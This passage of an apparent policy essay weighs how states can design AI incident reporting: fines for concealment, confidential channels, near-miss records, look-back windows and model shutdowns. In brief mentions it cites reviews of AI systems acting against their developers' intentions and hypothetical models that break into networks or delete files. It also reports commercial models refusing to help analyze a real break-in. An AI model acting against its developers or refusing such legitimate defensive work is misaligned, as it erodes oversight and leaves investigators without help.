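| $20 million | 48% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| $50 million | 20% | 19% | 17% | 13% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The size of the fine hardly matters if customers, courts and lawmakers would punish a cover-up severely. It matters most when a cover-up would cause little more outrage than the incident itself, and in those cases the original fines would have made a large difference.

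The result is even more sensitive to the cost of reporting. If reporting costs $2 million instead of $10 million, and being found out still costs $10 million plus the $1 million fine, the developer will report when the chance of discovery is at least 18 percent, instead of 91 percent. New York would have to raise the fine to $45 million to get the same result. Its confidentiality rules should reduce the harm to a developer's reputation from reporting, and any investigation the developer would have done anyway should not count as a cost of reporting.

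The arithmetic assumes that a developer acts as a single, careful decision-maker. In practice, a manager who fears for a promotion may hide an incident that the company would be better off reporting, and an engineer may report one that the company would prefer to hide. The arithmetic also depends on the chance of discovery, which nobody knows.

### Punishment or protection

Most proposals for AI incident reporting start from a conflict between punishing companies and learning from them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including dams, pesticides and railroads. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

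- whether its purpose is learning or accountability
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to actual harm an event has to come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two purposes call for opposite choices. A voluntary system won't attract reports if the agency that receives them can fine the sender. They suggest that a government with both purposes might need separate systems.

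*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's CSET, proposes something similar. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others, and the public would have its own channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. The proposal does not rely on voluntary reports alone because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

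Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also favored mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They warned that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggested protections or other incentives for those who report.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, leans further toward protection. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hoping that companies and governments would contribute. After eight years few have, which McGregor blames mainly on fear of lawsuits. McGregor advises companies to have lawyers turn internal incident data into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor also advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have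 ways to share information about software flaws and collecting it meets less political resistance.

Starting with security is practical, but which incidents that covers depends on how security is defined. Wei and Heim define security as protecting an AI system from outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. By that definition, a model that breaks into another company's network is a safety problem, although the company it attacked would call it a security incident.

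There is some evidence that compulsory reporting can improve conduct. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Consumers filed those complaints, so companies could not have produced the drop by reporting less. For AI, the evidence favors requiring developers to report severe harm, with penalties if they don't, and protecting developers who report near misses that only they would notice.

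### What should go on the record

A state could count incidents that a developer reported but did not correct, as well as unreported ones. A developer could now report the same failure ten times a year and change nothing, and New York could fine it only if it had also broken another requirement, such as its own framework. New York's new office can request information on what happens after an incident, so it could track repairs, but fining a developer for a poor repair would probably require an amendment.

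The main difficulty is deciding when a developer has corrected a problem. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files once in a million tasks, and retraining cuts this to once in ten million. At 50 million tasks a month, deletions would fall from about 50 a month to about five. A rule that treated every recurrence as an uncorrected incident would penalize the developer despite this 90 percent reduction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the related question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

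The record could also include near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm, so leaving out harmless events would discard most of the incidents a regulator could learn from. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reviewed cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and concluded that nearly all of them seem to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. It argues that a good reporting system would count the cases developers contained as well as the failures.

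Bommasani and colleagues recommended that officials start with a narrow definition, because broad ones have sometimes buried regulators in useless reports, and revise it regularly. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the definition affects which penalties work. A state can fine a company for hiding a death because both sides know that a death occurred. If it fined companies for leaving out near misses, they would probably argue about what counts as one or report everything.

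Narrow definitions can also create loopholes. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and Kesari found that companies failed to report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent.

### A channel separate from the enforcer

NASA can collect reports of pilots' mistakes partly because it has no power to punish them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many incident reports if they reflect badly on its own work, while an agency that doesn't regulate has less reason to discourage them.

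In August 2026, contributors from Cisco, Hugging Face, Nvidia and other companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry system for sharing information about AI security. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn affected organizations and publish advice on defenses, but it would not assign blame or enforce rules.

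In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who once reported a mistake to NASA, criticized the plan because no public body has a role like NASA's in aviation. Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. A reader commenting on the article doubted that the model would transfer, arguing that pilots report because they get limited immunity, which lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies after the summer's break-ins. Air traffic controllers can also see that a plane is off course without the pilot's report, while an AI oversight body has nothing like radar.

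Voluntary systems can struggle to attract and keep participants. The US rail regulator set up a confidential program modeled on the aviation one and also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good. An AI program could have the same trouble, since developers compete intensely and share little about their models.

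The European Union's aviation rules avoid this problem by making some reports compulsory while protecting the people who file them and removing their names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act. Removing names would work less well for AI because few companies train the most advanced models, so readers could identify the developer from a detailed report even if it wasn't named.

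A separate channel also doesn't protect a company in court. McGregor notes that plaintiffs' lawyers look for written records of harm to use as evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies with cyber insurance have buried investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

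Keeping incident reports out of court would probably bring in more of them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But people harmed by a model would then lose useful evidence. A compromise would be to protect the report but let courts obtain the developer's original logs, provided the developer is required to keep them.

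### Credit for early reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. A state could offer similar credit when an incident reveals that a developer broke its own framework. If New York waived the framework fine for prompt reports, a developer with a clean record that cared only about fines would report whenever there was any chance of discovery, instead of only when that chance was above 25 percent.

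It is harder to decide whether the credit should end after repeated use. If it never ends, a developer could break its framework every year and escape the fine each time by reporting promptly. If it ends after one use, a developer would have less reason to report the next incident, as with the leniency that the EPA and the FAA offer.

The NRC lets even nuclear plants with bad records avoid a fine by finding and fixing problems themselves, an approach that seems better suited to AI. This rewards developers for monitoring their models, but it depends on someone else having a real chance of finding what the developer missed.

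Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that developers could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That would encourage testing, but testing fails to predict many of the incidents worth reporting.

### Sources the developer does not control

An audit that checks incident reports against a developer's internal logs will find little if the logs are sparse. Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately document less. New York requires developers to keep, for five years, what they redact from published documents, but it has no similar rule for the logs an auditor would need. Requiring developers to keep those logs would add storage costs and raise privacy concerns, because the logs contain customers' conversations.

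Employees know about incidents that leave no trace in the logs. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, while a company may break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. State laws that make developers follow their frameworks have reduced this gap. Contractors may still lack protection, and employees who fear for their careers may stay silent even if the law protects them.

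Outside researchers could also find problems, but companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

Customers seldom report product problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem reported it to the shop or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a government agency. Users of an AI product would probably complain to the company that sold it, which may have built it on another company's model. A law could make sellers forward serious complaints to the developer and the state. These complaints could be valuable, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents in a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

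Victims are the most independent source, but they need the skill to notice and trace an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the July 2026 break-in. Some commercial AI models refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so the team finished the work on a model it ran itself. A hospital or a small business might never have noticed the intrusion.

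*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows why no single source of incident data is enough. Before an incident reaches a public database, someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If each of these six stages let through 80 percent of incidents, about 26 percent would reach the database. Those would mostly be sudden, dramatic harms to people with the means to complain.

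### How long to remember

The New York law sets no look-back window, so one violation could raise a developer's maximum fine indefinitely. Suppose a careless developer violates the law once a year on average and a careful one once every five years, both at random. The table shows each developer's chance of another violation within a given look-back window.

| Look-back window | Careless developer | Careful developer |
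|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 18% |
| 3 years | 95% | 45% |
| 5 years | 99% | 63% |

With a short window, more than a third of the careless developer's next violations come too late to draw the higher penalty. A long window covers nearly all of them but also many of the careful developer's, so the higher penalty does less to distinguish the two developers. With a longer window, each recorded violation can also raise penalties for longer, which gives developers more reason to keep violations off the record.

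A fixed number of years may be the wrong measure of when an entry should expire, since a record can stay clean just because nobody checked it. The NRC ties its window to inspections for this reason. A state with yearly audits could similarly let an entry expire after two audits in a row find no unreported incidents. This would give developers a clear way to regain a good record, which Harrington's model and the mine cases suggest is important.

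### Penalties other than fines

California officials released recommendations in November 2026 that would require independent oversight of AI developers and let the state order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

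A shutdown protects people even if the threat of one doesn't change the developer's conduct. It also costs the developer far more than a fine. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue that withdrew a model responsible for half its sales would lose about $290 million a week.

Whether that threat encourages reporting depends on what can lead to a suspension. If only concealment could, a developer for which reporting an incident would cost $10 million would report it once the chance of discovery passed about 3.5 percent. If an honest report could bring the same suspension, the developer would have little reason to report unless discovery was almost certain. But a state can't promise to leave a dangerous model running because its developer was honest. It could limit emergency orders to present danger, lift them as soon as the danger ends, and keep longer suspensions for concealment.

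Officials may also hesitate to use a penalty as large as withdrawing a model, because businesses and public services that depend on the model would suffer, as local economies do when supervisors act against a bank. Milder measures, such as extra audits or a limit on releasing new models until the developer fixes a problem, would harm customers less, and officials might be more willing to impose them.

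### Where the comparison with other industries fails

Most evidence on sanctions with memory comes from thousands or millions of drivers, restaurants or workplaces. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a researcher would have no similar, unpenalized companies to compare with those that were penalized. But the small number would let a state investigate every serious incident in depth, as aviation authorities do after a crash.

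Reportable incidents are also likely to be rare under the current definitions. If the industry averaged five a year, it would have two or fewer by chance in about one year in eight. A fall from five to two after a state raised its penalties would be weak evidence that the penalties had worked.

Regulators also lack an agreed way to measure exposure. Mine inspectors divide violations by inspection hours, and OSHA divides injuries by hours worked. If a developer's models have 10 incidents in one billion tasks one year and 20 incidents in 10 billion tasks the next, the count doubles but the rate falls by 80 percent. Tasks are a poor unit, though, since answering a question carries much less risk than running a company's servers for a week.

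AI systems also change faster than most regulated businesses. By the time a state proves a violation, the developer may have withdrawn the model and replaced the monitoring system that failed to catch the problem. The violation on the company's record may still be evidence of how the company is managed, but it is weaker evidence about the models the company now sells.

Finally, regulators and researchers don't agree on what an incident is. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition mostly requires actual harm, while California's clause on deception does not, and the AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Companies can exploit this uncertainty. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, under vague rules about which defects to disclose, gave regulators confusing answers and denied that problems affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles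 for the problem it had denied.
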